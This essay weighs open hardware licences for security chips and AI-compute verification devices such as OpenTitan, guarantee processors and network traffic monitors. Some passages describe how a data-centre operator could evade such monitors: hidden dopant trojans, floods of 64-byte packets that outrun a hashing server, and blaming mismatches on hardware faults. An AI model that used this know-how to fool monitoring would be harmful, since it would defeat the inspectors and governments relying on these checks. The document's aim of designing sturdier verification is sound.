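A server maker could take OpenTitan's design and, to save space, remove some of the circuits that stop attackers from working out secret keys by measuring the chip's power consumption. The chip would still work normally, and under Apache 2.0 the buyers might never learn of the change. Under CERN-OHL-S they would be entitled to the modified design and a record of the changes, and could pay a laboratory to examine it. This right matters more for a security chip than for a timing board, because a buyer who tests a timing board will probably notice if it keeps bad time.

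But only people who receive the product or its files have this right. A cloud company that made modified chips for its own data centres would not have to share the design with anyone. Customers who rent time on its servers never receive a chip, and neither do inspectors who visit the building. Customers and inspectors have the most reason to check a device that monitors AI, but they would need a contract, a law or a treaty to get the design.

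A CERN licence on a chip also does not cover the software that runs on it. In the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor's firmware would contain the rules, and the device might have to install an update every three months or stop the AI chip from working. A company could therefore publish the chip's full design and still keep the rules secret. CERN recommends version 3 of the GPL to designers who want the software to stay open too. It also suggests OSHWA's certification programme, which requires open licences for both hardware and software.

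### Does the chip match the design?

A published design shows what the factory should have made, but somebody has to examine the chips to check that the factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique for doing so gives enough protection. An attacker could hide a malicious circuit in a block from an outside supplier or swap the silicon inside the package. An attacker at the factory could also alter the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* says this change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope, because it adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged. One reader replied that statistical tests on the chip's output would catch the particular attack the paper describes.

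Some parts of an open chip are still closed. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists the memories, the power circuits, some of the sensors and the entropy source, which supplies random numbers. These belong to the chip maker or the factory. Keeping the entropy source closed is awkward because an attacker may be able to guess keys made from poor random numbers.

Laboratory tests can narrow the gap. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, exposed the silicon of production OpenTitan chips, fired lasers at it to cause errors and tried to extract secret keys. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several improvements for later chips. Fraunhofer AISEC worked with Google and lowRISC, so the evaluation was not fully independent. But the test methods are also public, and the institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation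 of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* invites others to repeat the measurements. Such tests provide evidence about the samples tested, but weaker evidence about chips manufactured later.

The two proposals for verifying AI use deal with this problem differently. Petrie and colleagues want all parties to monitor the supply chain of the guarantee processors until they are satisfied. The working paper advises against trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. It reports that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

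Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for such a chip by letting each side check the other's chip. The inspector trusts the processor that computes the hashes, but the operator does not. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre without electronics, therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator computes the same hashes and confirms that nothing else has left the building.

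The device also needs random numbers that neither side can control. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. In this scheme an open design is only an additional defence. The licence therefore matters less for the monitor than for the guarantee processor, which rival states would not accept without access to its design.

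### Arguments for and against publication

The OpenTitan project argues for publication as "security through transparency", meaning that outsiders can look for flaws and help to fix them. The Fraunhofer tests offer some support for this. A laboratory under a secrecy agreement could have found the same flaws, but publication also lets others check the laboratory's work. Google also argues that a company can choose between several suppliers or have the chip made itself. That choice is still mostly theoretical for small companies because, according to lowRISC, the current chips are not on the open market.

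The main argument against publication is that attackers can study the files too. They can build a replica, as the working paper acknowledges, and practise in secret until an attack works reliably. The owner of a vulnerable chip may be unable to repair it. *Silicon Commons*, from lowRISC, describes updating hardware in the field as "prohibitively expensive".

Test results published by Amodo Design, an engineering firm, could help both those trying to evade a network monitor and those designing one. The firm used an ordinary server to hash traffic on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that the server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with packets of 64 bytes. An operator with something to hide could conclude that a flood of tiny packets would get some data past such a monitor. The monitor's designers can conclude the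 same and add processors, or treat every missed packet as an alarm. Revealing the flaw now does little harm because no data centre depends on the device, but it would be much more serious if thousands were already installed.

Secrecy also matters less when a device relies on random checks. If an operator misreports a fraction p of its records and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

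1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand. An operator who had read the whole design would still not know which records the inspector would choose. The calculation assumes that every check gives the right answer. In practice, a hardware fault might cause a mismatch, and a cheating operator could try to blame a mismatch on such a fault.

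Projects that publish their designs can still keep a flaw private until they fix it, as OpenTitan does when someone reports one privately. CERN-OHL-S could interfere with this, because a manufacturer that sold a corrected chip would have to give its buyers the corrected design. The buyers could publish it, and anyone who compared it with the old design could find the flaw in chips still in use. Under Apache 2.0, the manufacturer could sell the corrected chip first and publish the design later. CERN-OHL-S has no provision for such a delay, and adding one would be sensible for security devices.

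Keeping the design secret is hardly an option for a monitor that two rival states have to accept, since neither would install a box it could not inspect. For an ordinary security chip, secrecy probably hinders amateurs more than intelligence services, which can afford to take chips apart. The case for publishing early, while changes are still cheap, is therefore stronger. Lucid Computing, a company that works on AI verification, plans to do this with its own system. It will fit two servers with equipment to verify where they are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company promises to let independent testers attack the result and to publish what they find.

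### The ventilators of 2020

Engineers have already considered the CERN licence for equipment that lives depend on. Version 2 came out when hospitals feared running out of ventilators, so Svorc and Katz recommended its reciprocal variants for emergency designs.

The licence could help a design and its improvements spread, but it could not establish that a machine was safe for a patient. It disclaims all warranties, and a factory can build a good design badly. Medical regulators had to make that judgement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration opened an emergency route for ventilators in March 2020, but manufacturers still had to meet its criteria for safety, performance and labelling. A hospital could use a CERN notice to find the design, but not to check whether its machine had met those criteria.

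A company designing a ventilator wanted its logo on the circuit board. In one of its published answers, CERN advised the company to leave the logo out of the licensed files, since others might build even an unmodified board badly enough to damage the company's reputation. CERN suggested a separate certification programme that would let only manufacturers meeting the company's standards use its name. Anyone could then build the ventilator, and buyers could tell which versions the company had approved.

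OpenTitan has a similar arrangement. The Apache licence lets anyone make the chip, but a separate trade mark policy covers the OpenTitan name and logo. Formal security certification is a further step, and it still costs money when the design is open. It takes considerable effort and specialist laboratories, and part of the process is confidential. OpenTitan gives its detailed certification documents only to commercial members.

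The comparison with ventilators has a limit. A hospital wants its ventilator to work, so a medical regulator mainly looks for mistakes. The owner of a data centre might prefer its monitor to fail, and the manufacturer might be working for a rival government, so whoever certifies the monitor also has to look for sabotage and keep checking after installation.

### Choosing a variant

lowRISC chose Apache 2.0 because it wants as many companies as possible to use its designs, and the licence asks little of them. Serrano agrees that Apache means "less friction for adoption", because lawyers and developers already know it. CERN-OHL-P is similar but has a harsher penalty for patent suits. A permissive licence makes sense when the main danger is that companies will not bother to add a security chip at all, since the buyers of a product without one have nothing to inspect.

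CERN-OHL-S would be almost unusable for Caliptra. A company that built the block into an AI processor would have to publish the design of the whole processor, because it would be a larger work containing Caliptra. Nvidia and AMD would be unlikely to agree to that. Under CERN-OHL-W, the weakly reciprocal variant, they would have to publish only their changes to Caliptra, provided the interface was documented, and could use the chip factories' closed libraries. If buyers need to see changes to a security block, CERN-OHL-W is the better choice, though some companies might prefer a closed alternative to an unfamiliar licence.

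CERN-OHL-S is better suited to a separate monitor that consists of a circuit board and an FPGA. The operator and the inspector both want to see every change, since a small one could leak the operator's secrets or hide its traffic from the inspector. The monitor also does not become part of anyone's AI processor, so the duty to share covers only the monitor. Slower adoption matters less, because an agreement that required monitoring could also specify the device.

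The designer would still have to choose components carefully. Under CERN-OHL-S, a manufacturer does not have to publish the design of a chip that anyone can obtain, but current OpenTitan chips do not clearly meet that test. A manufacturer that used one might have to publish the chip's complete design, including the portions that belong to the factory. A tamper-proof enclosure raises a different problem because it is easy to redraw without the licensed files, as other mechanical parts are. CERN suggests the permissive variant for such objects and gives a crowbar as an example.

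Much of this hardware does not exist yet, so its funders can still influence the terms. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from an American think tank, calls for an open research programme with public backing. A government that funded one could release the resulting designs under CERN-OHL-S or CERN-OHL-W. It could also use its grants and purchase contracts to require companies to show inspectors any modified version they use, including versions they make for their own data centres and never sell.
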